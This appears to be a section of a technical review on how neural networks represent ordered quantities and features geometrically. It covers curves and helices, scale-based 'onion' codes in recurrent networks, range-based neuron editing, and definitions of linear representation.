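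Letting directions overlap reduces the number of dimensions needed. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that when at most k of m features are present at once, linear readouts can approximately recover all the features from a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m, and that nearly this many are necessary. With one class present at a time, k is 1, so the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of classes. Squaring the number of classes then doubles the dimensions, whereas on a single line it roughly squares the range. Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout doesn't significantly increase the number of features that can be stored.

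A model can represent two classes at once if each has its own direction. Suppose they share one direction instead, with a recipe at 2, a review at 4 and a contract at 8. A recipe and a review together then add up to 6, which is halfway between a review and a contract. Levels along a single direction therefore suit alternatives that exclude each other, such as the possible values of a count.

### Why a curve separates neighbours better

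A network can also represent a quantity along a curve instead of a ray, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with character counts, using a curve in six dimensions. To decide whether the next word fits on a line, the model has to distinguish nearby counts over a range of about 150. In their work on line-breaking, first published by Anthropic in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model uses a curve because a ray would either crowd the counts together or require far longer vectors for large counts than for small ones. Normalization layers would make counts on a ray even harder to distinguish, because they remove overall scale.

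On a curve that winds around the origin, counts can stay far apart while every vector keeps the same length. Take 150 values with neighbours 4σ apart. Around a circle, the radius only has to be 95.5σ. Adding a second circle, in two further dimensions, that the curve goes around five times as fast gives

v(t) = (r/√2)(cos t, sin t, cos 5t, sin 5t)

As t goes from 0 to 2π, the fast circle pushes neighbouring values apart, and the slow one separates values that the fast circle puts in the same place. The necessary radius falls to 26.5σ. In all of these arrangements about 4.6% of values are misread:

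| Arrangement of 150 values | Dimensions | Longest vector |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line starting at zero | 1 | 596σ |
| Straight line centred on zero | 1 | 298σ |
| Circle | 2 | 95.5σ |
| Slow and fast circles | 4 | 26.5σ |
| One perpendicular direction each | 150 | about 4.5σ |

The first and last values would be neighbours on these closed loops, so a network that counts characters needs a curve with two ends. Equal lengths also make biases unnecessary. The squared distance between an activation x and a stored value v_k is ‖x‖² − 2x · v_k + ‖v_k‖². If all the v_k have the same norm, the nearest one has the largest dot product with x, and rescaling x doesn't change which one that is.

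Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve does not separate every count cleanly. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes, one per count, and the probes' estimates after the first layer had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. Each probe also responded faintly to counts some distance from its own. This pattern, known as ringing, appears whenever many points have to fit into few dimensions. When the researchers simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelling the rest, the points formed a similarly rippled curve.

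A curve is also easier to compare with another curve. An attention head computes where to attend by taking dot products between transformed activations. If the character count and the line width each lay along a single direction, the dot product would be their product. A count of 40 in a line of width 45 would score 1,800, and a count of 60 in a line of width 100 would score 6,000, although only the first line is about to end. With curves, the head's weights can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and the dot product is then largest just before the line is full. Several heads do this with different offsets. One head alone would produce similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of the heads' outputs separates the two.

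Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word each need only about 15 values. Their curves bend only moderately and lie at right angles to each other, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. The moderate bending agrees with the capacity calculation, in which a line that covers a short range doesn't have to bend much.

The curve seems to form because the task requires it. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at a fixed width. The counting curve emerged suddenly, just as the predictions became accurate. Removing the subspace that contains the curve had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

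### Lines and curves in trained networks

Other ordered quantities occupy different numbers of dimensions. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, averaged the activations for each value of several quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table column, one dimension captured more than 90% of the variance between the averages. Indentation needed two or three dimensions, and a number's order of magnitude needed four or five.

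The bracket result is only weak evidence for levels on a line. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 differs from them. Across the three models, probes identified the depth of only 53% to 57% of held-out tokens. The single dimension may mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them. Table columns provide stronger evidence, because probes identified which of nine columns a token was in at least 98% of the time. But the probes used the whole activation, so their accuracy doesn't show that the line alone is enough to identify the column.

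*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* describes earlier experiments by Kantamneni and Tegmark on how three mid-sized language models represent whole numbers. The numbers lay on a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and interventions showed that the models used this helix to add and subtract. Short periods separate neighbouring numbers and long ones separate distant numbers, as with the fast and slow circles.

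A network can encode the order of numbers along one direction and most of what identifies each number in other dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues trained a small attention network to report the largest number so far in a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000. One direction accounted for 70% of the variance in the embeddings, and the coefficient along it rose almost steadily with the number. To test what this direction did, they replaced part of a number's embedding with the same part from a larger number. Replacing only the coefficient along this direction made the network treat the number as larger in 40% of the relevant cases, but made it report the larger number in under 1%. When they replaced everything else instead, the network reported the larger number in 92% of cases but treated the original as larger in under 3%.

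The network's output layer had no biases, so it could not have identified the numbers from their positions along a ray. Hindupur and colleagues therefore trained a variant with suitable output biases. It developed the same division of labour, with 69% of the variance along the main direction. Evidently, training did not put many classes on a line just because the output layer could read them there. One possible reason is that attention blends embeddings. If the numbers were equally spaced along a line, giving 98% of the attention to 900 and 2% to 100 would produce the embedding for 884. With separate directions, 900 would still be by far the strongest.

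A larger model also compares numbers along a line. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lay on a curve, but changing the coefficient along a single direction was enough to affect the answer. The intervention changed which position the model treated as holding the larger number, and the model reported the number already there. When activations from a prompt comparing 60 with 10 are inserted into one comparing 3 with 10, the model answers 3, not 60.

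An attention head brings together the two numbers, each encoded along its own direction, and some MLP neurons in layer 14 then respond only to limited ranges of one or both. A single neuron can do this because Qwen's MLP neurons are gated, meaning they multiply one linear readout by a second that has passed through a soft threshold. In a simplified version, (5 − z) × ReLU(z − 3) is positive only between 3 and 5, so the half-line result doesn't apply. The neurons that read each direction divide it into ranges, while the coefficient along it still follows the size of the number. Some of the layer 14 neurons compare the two numbers within their own range, and neurons in layer 15 combine these comparisons into one direction that records which number is larger.

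## A recurrent network that stores sequence positions as scales

The clearest example from trained networks of size representing something other than an amount comes from recurrent networks, an older architecture than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores everything it will need later in a single activation vector, the state, which it updates at every token. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat random sequences. In the smallest networks, a given token added a vector with roughly the same direction to the state wherever it occurred, and the size of that vector indicated the token's position.

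Each sequence had up to nine tokens from a set of 30, followed by a marker for the start of the repetition. By the time the marker appeared, the network's state had to hold the whole sequence. The states ranged from 48 to 1,024 numbers, or units. The smallest networks repeated 95% of unseen sequences without a mistake, and networks with 128 or more units made almost no mistakes.

### Two tokens on one line

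Take just two tokens, A and B, with perpendicular directions, and sequences of length two. Suppose the first token enters the state with scale 1 and the second with scale 0.1. There are four possible states:

| Sequence | Coefficient along A | Coefficient along B | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 0 | 1.1 | B |
| BA | 0.1 | 1 | A |
| AB | 1 | 0.1 | B |
| AA | 1.1 | 0 | A |

The two coefficients add up to 1.1, so all four states lie on one line. The first token is A whenever the coefficient along A is above 0.5, so a linear readout with a threshold can find it. But the second token alternates B, A, B, A along the line. Separating the As from the Bs requires splitting the line at three points, and a linear readout with a threshold can split it at only one, so no such readout can find the second token.

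Subtracting the first token reveals the second, because only the second token's coefficient remains. If the first token is A, subtracting 1 from the coefficient along A turns AB into (0, 0.1) and AA into (0.1, 0). If the first token is B, subtracting 1 from the coefficient along B turns BB into (0, 0.1) and BA into (0.1, 0).

So a coefficient of 0.1 along A means that A came second, not that A is weakly present or uncertain. The scales work like decimal places, where 1.1 can only be a one in the units place and a one in the tenths place.

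Each added position doubles the number of states on the line, and the last token still alternates from one state to the next. Nine positions give 512 states and 511 cuts, and a readout with one hidden layer would need roughly one unit per cut. Removing the tokens one at a time instead takes one comparison per position.

### How closing gates create the scales

The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update their state like this:

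h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here h_{t−1} is the old state and u_t is the new content, which the network computes from the current token and the old state. The gate z_t is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Where the gate is 0.2, the new state is 80% old state and 20% new content.

If we ignore the influence of the old state on u_t, a token's share of the final state is the gate value at its own step, multiplied by (1 − gate) for every later step. A gate that stays at 0.5 over three tokens gives them shares of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the last token has the largest share. A gate that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.05 gives shares of about 0.61, 0.19 and 0.05, so the first token has the largest share.

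Csordás and colleagues saw this second pattern in a network with 64 units, where all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates closed abruptly and at different times. Each closing gate froze its unit, so different units stored different positions.

### Decoding by successive subtraction

The output layer scores every token, and the token with the largest scale in the state scores highest. The network receives that token as its next input and uses it to determine what to subtract from the state. After the subtraction, the token with the next largest scale scores highest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

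They also built a toy model with the procedure written into its equations. Each token enters at 0.4 times the scale of the one before, which gives 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. The sequence ABA then has a coefficient of 1.16 along A and 0.4 along B:

1. A is larger, so the model outputs A and subtracts 1, leaving 0.16 along A and 0.4 along B.
2. B is now larger, so the model outputs B and subtracts 0.4, leaving only 0.16 along A.
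3. The model outputs A.

The ratio has to be below 0.5. At 0.4, all later tokens add up to at most 0.67 of the current one, so they can't outweigh it even if they are all the same token. At 0.6, the sequence ABBB would have a coefficient of 1 along A and 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176 along B, and the model would wrongly start with B. With the ratio at 0.4, all five trained copies of the toy model repeated their test sequences perfectly.

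### Editing the state

To find out how the real networks stored their tokens, Csordás and colleagues edited the final state to change one or more tokens, then let the unmodified network continue from there. They counted an edit as a success only if the whole output sequence was correct.

The researchers first made the usual linear assumption that each position has its own subspace, a group of dimensions reserved for it. They trained a rotation of the state and an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions, then overwrote one position's dimensions with values from another sequence. A variant reserved a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens (a bigram). Pairs suit a network that receives its own outputs, since it can look up the token it has just produced and output the token that follows it in the pair.

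The scale-based edit adds a multiple of the difference between two token vectors:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

The scale s_j depends only on the position j. Training sets the token vectors e along with g, γ, β and b. In the two-token example, changing the second token of AB to A means adding 0.1 × (A − B), which moves the state from (1, 0.1) to (1.1, 0), the state for AA.

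| Units | One subspace per position | One subspace per bigram | Scale-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In networks with 64 units, only the scale-based edit works. As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1 instead of learning them, and the edit's accuracy fell to 21%. Networks with 512 or more units have a separate linear subspace for each position.

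The scale-based edit in the right-hand column also succeeds in the large networks, which do have linear subspaces, so its success alone can't show that a network uses scales. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the edit can imitate the large networks' gates, because s_j has a separate decay for every unit. These separate decays can also change a contribution's direction. If the decay multiplies one unit by 0.4 per position and another by 0.6, a contribution of (1, 1) becomes (0.4, 0.6) one position later, a turn of about 11 degrees.

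The evidence that the small networks store positions as scales is stronger, because the linear methods fail there and the gates close at the same time. Probe results also support this. A linear probe recovered the complete sequence from the final state of the 64-unit networks 1% of the time, and a multilayer perceptron did so 4% of the time. A probe that subtracted one token after another succeeded 97% of the time.

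### Why only small networks do this

Csordás and colleagues attribute the network's use of scales to its limited number of dimensions. Giving each of 30 tokens its own direction in each of nine positions would take 270 directions, which is a lot for 64 dimensions. With scales, 30 directions are enough.

Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers also trained networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating a sequence. With 64 units, these networks solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe recovered 89% of their sequences. So a linearly readable code fits into 64 units, but the networks with feedback learned a different one. Feedback makes peeling possible, and without it the networks did not learn the onion code at any size. Space does seem to matter more at 48 units, where the networks without feedback struggled with the task while those with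 feedback still got 95% of sequences right.

The code is also best suited to networks that retrieve tokens in order or in reverse order. A network that needed only the fifth token would first have to remove the first four.

Numerical precision also limits the length of the sequence. At the toy model's ratio of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about 0.008, so adding 0.0007 to 1 gives 1. The GRUs nevertheless learned the code easily in this format. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many units carry redundant copies, which together preserve information that a single unit would lose.

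The paper presents the result as a counterexample to the strong claim that networks represent all features linearly, although whether it is one depends on what "linear" means. It also argues that large language models might learn similar codes, because they have to compress an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream. The paper doesn't test this, and the networks without feedback suggest that pressure to compress may not be enough, because a later computation also has to be able to separate the layers of the code.

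### Later tests in other networks

In the closest follow-up, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) found the shrinking scales again, but not the fixed direction. They studied a 128-unit long short-term memory network (LSTM), another kind of gated recurrent network, that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). To isolate each phoneme's contribution, they subtracted the network's state before the phoneme from its state after.

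The contributions shrank from the start of the word to the end. In untrained networks of the same design they stayed the same size, so the decline comes from training. Direction also changed with position, so that a phoneme's contributions pointed in similar directions at neighbouring positions and were almost perpendicular at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which the contribution shrinks and rotates by a fixed angle with each position.

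They compared the two accounts by replacing one phoneme in the stored word:

| Edit | Result is a made-up word | Result is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 10% |
| Onion (scale formula of Csordás and colleagues) | 63% | 90% |
| Spiral (decay and rotation) | 72% | 93% |

The spiral edit's advantage came mostly from the fourth position onwards, where the scales are too small to tell positions apart well. The spiral edit also had fewer trainable parameters than the onion edit, so extra flexibility doesn't explain the gain. Subspace edits did better when both the original and the edited word were real, reaching 57% with one subspace per position and 70% with one per pair of neighbouring positions. The onion and spiral edits exceeded 99% in that case. These results all come from one trained network, as Momeni and colleagues acknowledge.

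They looked for the same decline in the human brain, using electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine epilepsy patients who listened to short sentences. The change in response from one phoneme to the next shrank over a word, even among phonemes that were about equally predictable. This resembles the primacy gradient in theories of human memory, where earlier items in a list are more strongly active. The recordings can't show whether the brain uses this difference in size, and there were too few repetitions to test for a rotation.

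Other recurrent networks solve similar tasks without scales. *Brain-like slot representation for sequence working memory in recurrent neural networks* describes two solutions that emerged when networks learned to recall items in order. Some networks stored each item in its own subspace and handled sequence lengths they had never seen, while others used subspaces that changed over time and failed on new lengths. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, found that the arrangement of features depends on the size of the network and what it has to remember. This fits the differences between small and large GRUs, but they did not test the onion code.

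In transformers, the best evidence for a similar code comes from a toy model. *Order by Scale* reports that a small transformer with attention blocks but no MLPs stored the order of two items in a weighted sum of their vectors. The relative size of the two contributions encoded the order. If the weights were, for example, 0.7 for the first item and 0.3 for the second, the sequences BB, BA, AB and AA would have coefficients of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 along A. The second item alternates along this scale, as it does in the GRU example.

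*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* examined such a toy model with SAEs. In one SAE, the value of a single latent correlated at 0.81 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. Rescaling that latent made the model swap the two items in half of its outputs, and in 78% of those where the latent was active. Recording only whether the latent was on or off would have missed the order of the items.

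*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested whether five transformer attention heads that write position information into the residual stream encode it in the length of the vectors they add. Length correlated only weakly with position, at most 0.31 in absolute value. The heads instead wrote position as a smooth curve in two dimensions, the same format as the model's position embeddings.

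## Do single neurons assign different concepts to different activation ranges?

The onion code appeared in small recurrent networks with one narrow task. A much broader claim concerns the neurons of ordinary language models, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose that each of these concepts occupies its own range of values on the neuron. If they are right, bands are common in transformers, and a researcher could remove one concept by editing a neuron only while its value lies in that concept's range. (The journal version appeared in 2026.)

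Haider and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream, so its value can be negative. In most other work on transformers, a neuron is an MLP unit with its own activation function.

### Erasing a class from part of a neuron

The researchers studied four language models. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 were fine-tuned to classify text, while Llama-3.2-3B classified it from a few examples in the prompt. The texts came from five labelled datasets, including AG-News, which sorts news items into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and DBPedia-14, which sorts encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories. For each class, the researchers recorded every neuron's value at the token from which the model predicts the label.

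Within one class, a neuron's values roughly follow a bell curve, and the curves for different classes have different means. In Llama, the average kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was between 3.2 and 4.0 across the datasets. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The method built on this observation, NeuronLens, assigns each class the range

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values on that class. For a normal distribution, the range covers 98.8% of the values.

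To erase a class, Haider and colleagues selected the neurons with the largest average absolute values on it: half of all neurons in BERT and GPT-2, and 30% in Llama. They set each selected neuron to zero whenever its value fell inside the range. For comparison, they set the same neurons to zero on every input. The table gives the accuracy lost on the target class and on the other classes:

| Model and dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Others, whole neuron | Others, range |
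|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.155 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 0.810 | 0.782 | 0.154 | 0.015 |
| Llama, AG-News | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.660 | 0.484 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.663 |

The range edit suppresses the target class about as thoroughly and does less harm to the other classes. The remaining harm is small in GPT-2 but large in Llama. Llama classified all of these news items correctly before the edit, but afterwards it misclassified almost half of those in the other classes.

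Range edits also did less damage to general ability. Erasing AG-News classes by editing whole neurons raised Llama's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text from 7.0 to 12.8, while range edits raised it only to 8.0. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 0.53 to 0.51 with whole-neuron edits and stayed at 0.53 with range edits. Range edits also worked on single words. When the target was the pronoun "they", accuracy on other pronouns fell by 0.40 with whole-neuron edits and by 0.09 with range edits, even though the range edit suppressed "they" more strongly.

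In some exceptions, editing ranges harmed the other classes more than editing whole neurons did. With Sci/Tech as the target in GPT-2, the other classes lost 0.080 with ranges and 0.024 with whole neurons. The probability that the model gave to their correct labels fell by 0.510 with ranges and 0.037 with whole neurons. In layer 10 of GPT-2, with emotions as the classes, the average harm to the other classes was also greater with ranges (0.23 against 0.14).

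### How far the ranges overlap

Haider and colleagues' appendix shows that the overlap between concepts varies greatly across models and datasets, although they describe it as minimal. They compared pairs of classes on individual neurons and measured overlap by how well the neuron's value alone tells the two classes apart. The overlap was more than half in 8% of these comparisons for BERT on DBPedia-14, 50% for GPT-2 on AG-News, 56% for Llama on AG-News and 76% for Llama on the emotion dataset.

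Even when the curves are fairly distinct, the ranges can overlap heavily, because five standard deviations is a wide interval. Suppose two classes have the same standard deviation and means that are d standard deviations apart. The share of the other class's values that falls inside the target's range is then

Φ(2.5 − d) − Φ(−2.5 − d)

| Distance between means | Other class's values inside the range |
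|---|---|
| 0σ | 98.8% |
| 1σ | 93.3% |
| 2σ | 69.1% |
| 3σ | 30.9% |
| 5σ | 0.6% |

At a distance of two standard deviations, the neuron is already a good classifier. It gives a random text from the higher class a larger value than one from the lower class 92% of the time. But an edit to the target's range would also change 69% of the other class's values. The distance must be four or five standard deviations for a range to belong almost entirely to one class.

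### Shifted bell curves without bands

Classes can have different average values on a neuron even if the neuron represents a single graded property. For example, a neuron might track how much a text is about money, with means of 0 for Sports, 1 for World, 3 for Sci/Tech and 5 for Business, and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A researcher would find four bell curves and could draw a range around each, but all four ranges would represent amounts of the same property.

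The "alphabet neurons" in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) are a real case of this sort. Each is most active on a token that consists of a single letter and less active on tokens that begin with that letter. The content differs between the two levels, but both reflect how well the token matches that one letter.

A neuron partly aligned with several feature directions would produce the same pattern. Suppose the Sports direction has the entry −0.1 at some coordinate and the Business direction has 0.2. A feature value of 10 then moves the coordinate by −1 on sports texts and by +2 on business texts. Every text also contains many other features that add small, largely independent contributions to the coordinate, and the sum of such contributions tends towards a normal distribution. So superposition alone predicts bell curves with different means. This is the same interference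 problem as with the ferry texts on the bridge direction, extended to a whole set of classes.

The example texts from Llama don't settle whether single neurons assign different concepts to different activation ranges. According to Haider and colleagues, values of neuron 1525 near the Sci/Tech mean correspond to core technology news, while the lower end of the range shifts toward World and Sports and the upper end toward Business. But one of the "Sports" examples is mainly a science story, about a gene that turned ordinary mice into marathon runners, so the subject seems to change gradually. The labels were also written by a language model that knew which end of the range each text came from.

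### Why the range edit does less damage

A range edit changes fewer activations than a whole-neuron edit, and it changes the fewest on texts unlike the target. For example, if 1,000 selected neurons each have class means 2σ apart, the range edit sets about 988 of them to zero on a target text and about 691 on a text from the other class. The whole-neuron edit sets all 1,000 to zero on both. If setting more activations to zero makes a text harder to classify, the range edit will reduce accuracy less on the other class, whatever the values mean. The small rise in perplexity may have the same cause, since values on ordinary Wikipedia text probably fall outside the news ranges more often than values on news do.

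Another experiment in the paper fits this account. Haider and colleagues widened the AG-News ranges in GPT-2 step by step. With a half-width of 0.3σ, which covers about 24% of a class's values, the target accuracy was 0.90. It fell to 0.78 at 0.9σ (63%) and 0.61 at 2.4σ (98%). Accuracy fell steadily as more values were changed and levelled off when few were left to change.

The strength of the edit matters as well. Haider and colleagues tried a gentler version, which multiplied the selected values by a constant below 1 instead of setting them to zero. Averaged over the 14 DBPedia classes, Llama lost this much accuracy:

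| Edit | Target class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the whole neuron | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Zero inside the range | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Shrink the whole neuron | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Shrink inside the range | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Shrinking all of a neuron's activations affected the other classes far less than zeroing only those inside the ranges, but it also had a weaker effect on the target class. An edit can therefore become more selective just by becoming smaller. When both edits shrink activations, the range-based edit still has an advantage, but it is also the smaller edit because it changes fewer activations.

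### Controls that would separate the explanations

One control would set selected neurons to zero at random, matching the number that the range edit sets to zero in each text. If the ranges hold separate concepts, the random edit should hurt the other classes more, because it also removes values outside the target's range, where the other classes' content is supposed to be. If only the number of changes matters, the two edits should do equal harm.

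Researchers could also repeat the procedure on random directions in the residual stream, since its coordinate axes are not natural units of meaning. If activations along random directions also formed bell curves with shifted means, and edits along those directions were equally selective, the ranges would reflect how the classes differ across the whole space rather than anything particular to neurons.

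The most direct control would change one neuron's value while holding the rest of the activation fixed. If each range represents a different concept, moving the value across a boundary should have a far larger effect than moving it the same distance within a range.

Haider and colleagues report none of these controls. They varied the kind of edit, the width of the ranges, the layer and the share of neurons. They mostly compared range edits with whole-neuron edits. In an appendix, they also compared range edits with two edits along the direction between class averages.

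The choice of layer makes it even less likely that later computation distinguishes bands within a neuron's activation range. Haider and colleagues judged GPT-2's twelfth and last layer the most suitable for the edit. Only a normalization layer and a linear output layer follow it, so no later MLP could pick out a middle range of one neuron. Comparing the scores of several classes can still divide the neuron's range into bands, but only if the classes' weights and offsets have the right pattern, which the paper does not examine.

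### Ranges in image networks

Researchers assigned concepts to activation ranges in image networks before they did so in language models. Earlier methods for image networks described each neuron by the inputs that produced its top 0.5% of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended such a method to all non-zero activations. The extended method divides each neuron's activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm. For each range, it then searches for the combination of up to three labelled concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that best matches the image regions where the activation falls in that range.

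In ResNet18, an image classifier, one neuron had the labels windmill, closet and amusement park in different activation ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemic, meaning that they responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the five ranges. Mu and Andreas had earlier put the figure at 31%, looking only at the highest activations. Both judgements are subjective, as La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge. Checking five ranges also gives a neuron five chances to seem polysemic. If the chance were 31% in each range and independent of the others, 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of neurons would qualify. Real ranges are not independent, and neurons also counted as polysemic if they had unrelated labels in two different ranges, but checking more ranges could explain much of the increase.

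The lowest activation range usually had no specific concept. In 93% of the neurons, the algorithm gave it a default label such as "black or blue or grey", which it also produced for untrained networks. Higher ranges tended to match more specific objects, and within an image, the weaker activations often surrounded the object that caused the strong ones. If a neuron's response fades towards the edge of an object, the algorithm will label its low activations as background even if the neuron has no separate code for backgrounds.

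In a DenseNet layer without a ReLU, where values can be negative, the default labels moved to the middle range, around zero, and specific concepts appeared at both ends. This is good evidence that positive and negative values can correspond to different concepts, which requires only one boundary, at zero.

La Rosa and colleagues also tested whether the network uses all five ranges. Masking the activations in the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, and masking any one of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%, so weak activations do affect its predictions. But the test counted every changed prediction, whether or not it involved the concept assigned to the masked range.

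Oikarinen and Weng (*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, 2024) agree that the highest activations account for only a small part of a neuron's causal effect, and that weaker ones often come from very different inputs. They explain this by describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, without assigning separate concepts to different activation ranges. A neuron with a weight of 3 for dogs and 1 for lawns would have the value 1 on a lawn, 3 on a dog and 4 on a dog on a lawn. Low and high values would then reflect different content, even though the neuron only adds up the contributions of each concept. Two concepts with a weight of 1 each and a faint dog could also add up to 3, so that value would have no fixed meaning.

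### Token categories in GPT2-XL

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, tested whether segments of a neuron's activation range correspond to categories of tokens. They studied MLP neurons in the first layers of GPT2-XL, using the 100 tokens that activated each neuron most strongly on average. They found a weak relationship. The categories overlapped across segments, and tokens within a segment were not very similar to one another. Similarity increased only towards the highest activations.

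A follow-up, *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), proposes an additive explanation, in which a token gets a very high activation by belonging to several of a neuron's sub-categories at once. Pichat and colleagues defined these sub-categories by the tokens that the neuron shared with its most strongly connected neurons in the previous layer. For each of 614 neurons, they compared the ten of the 100 tokens that activated it most with the ten that activated it least. In 78% of the neurons, the most activating tokens were closer on average to the sub-categories as a whole, though the average difference in cosine similarity was only 0.027.

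This doesn't directly contradict Haider and colleagues, who also saw heavy overlap in the early layers of GPT-2 and saw news topics start to separate around layers 5 and 6. The two groups also studied different kinds of neuron, and the top 100 tokens provide no evidence about weak or negative values. Still, the most direct test for separate segments did not find them.

### Neurons and learned directions

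A neuron whose typical inputs change with its value does not necessarily lie along a feature direction. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that in networks like AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components (the directions of greatest variance) are significantly more interpretable than neurons. MLP neurons in language models may be better units than this result suggests, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that they are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. However, NeuronLens assigns its ranges to residual-stream coordinates, which that result does not cover.

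Haider and colleagues also tried the method on learned directions, using two SAEs from Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. For each DBPedia class, they selected strongly active latents. Switching these latents off completely reduced accuracy on the other classes by 0.169 with the narrower SAE and 0.175 with the wider one. Switching them off only inside the class's activation range reduced it by 0.140 and 0.098. Perplexity rose by 9.5 and 6.2 when they switched the latents off completely, and by less than 1 when they did so only inside the range.

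They take this as a sign that latents still mix related concepts. The comparison has the same weakness as before, because the range edit leaves more activations unchanged, and a latent that measured the intensity of a single concept could produce the same result. There is good evidence that a neuron's typical content changes with its activation value, and that its strongest activations are a poor guide to the rest. Both claims are less certain for learned directions. No one in this line of work has shown, for either neurons or learned directions, that later layers treat the ranges as separate categories. The bracket-counting channel in the weight-sparse transformers is a better example of a coordinate with distinct levels, because the researchers traced how a later layer uses its value.

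## Can definitions of linear representation accommodate magnitude?

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers use the hypothesis only to justify a linear tool, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Csordás and colleagues present their onion code, which stores positions as magnitudes, as a counterexample, but whether it is one depends on which of the field's several definitions of linear representation one uses.

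### What the definitions require

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if the activation is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …, where W_i is the direction of feature i and x_i is its value. They add that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. Although they call W_i a direction, in the formula it is a vector with a length, and the formula allows two features to have vectors that point the same way.

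Olah, a co-author of that paper, criticised the definition in his July 2024 note for Anthropic for conflating two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the mathematical claim much deeper and gives it two conditions. The first, composition as addition, is that the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, is that stretching or shrinking a feature's vector changes how intense the feature is but not what it means. Olah also suggests a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but he isn't confident that it belongs in the definition.

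*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) sets out several grades of linear readability. The most lenient requires only a flat boundary that separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it. A stricter version requires a linear function, plus a constant, that returns the feature's value to within a small error on every input. Another version passes the readouts through a ReLU and requires only that the error be small on average.

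Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes the weak hypothesis that networks represent some features linearly from the strong hypothesis that they represent all or the vast majority of features this way. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong version much more speculative.

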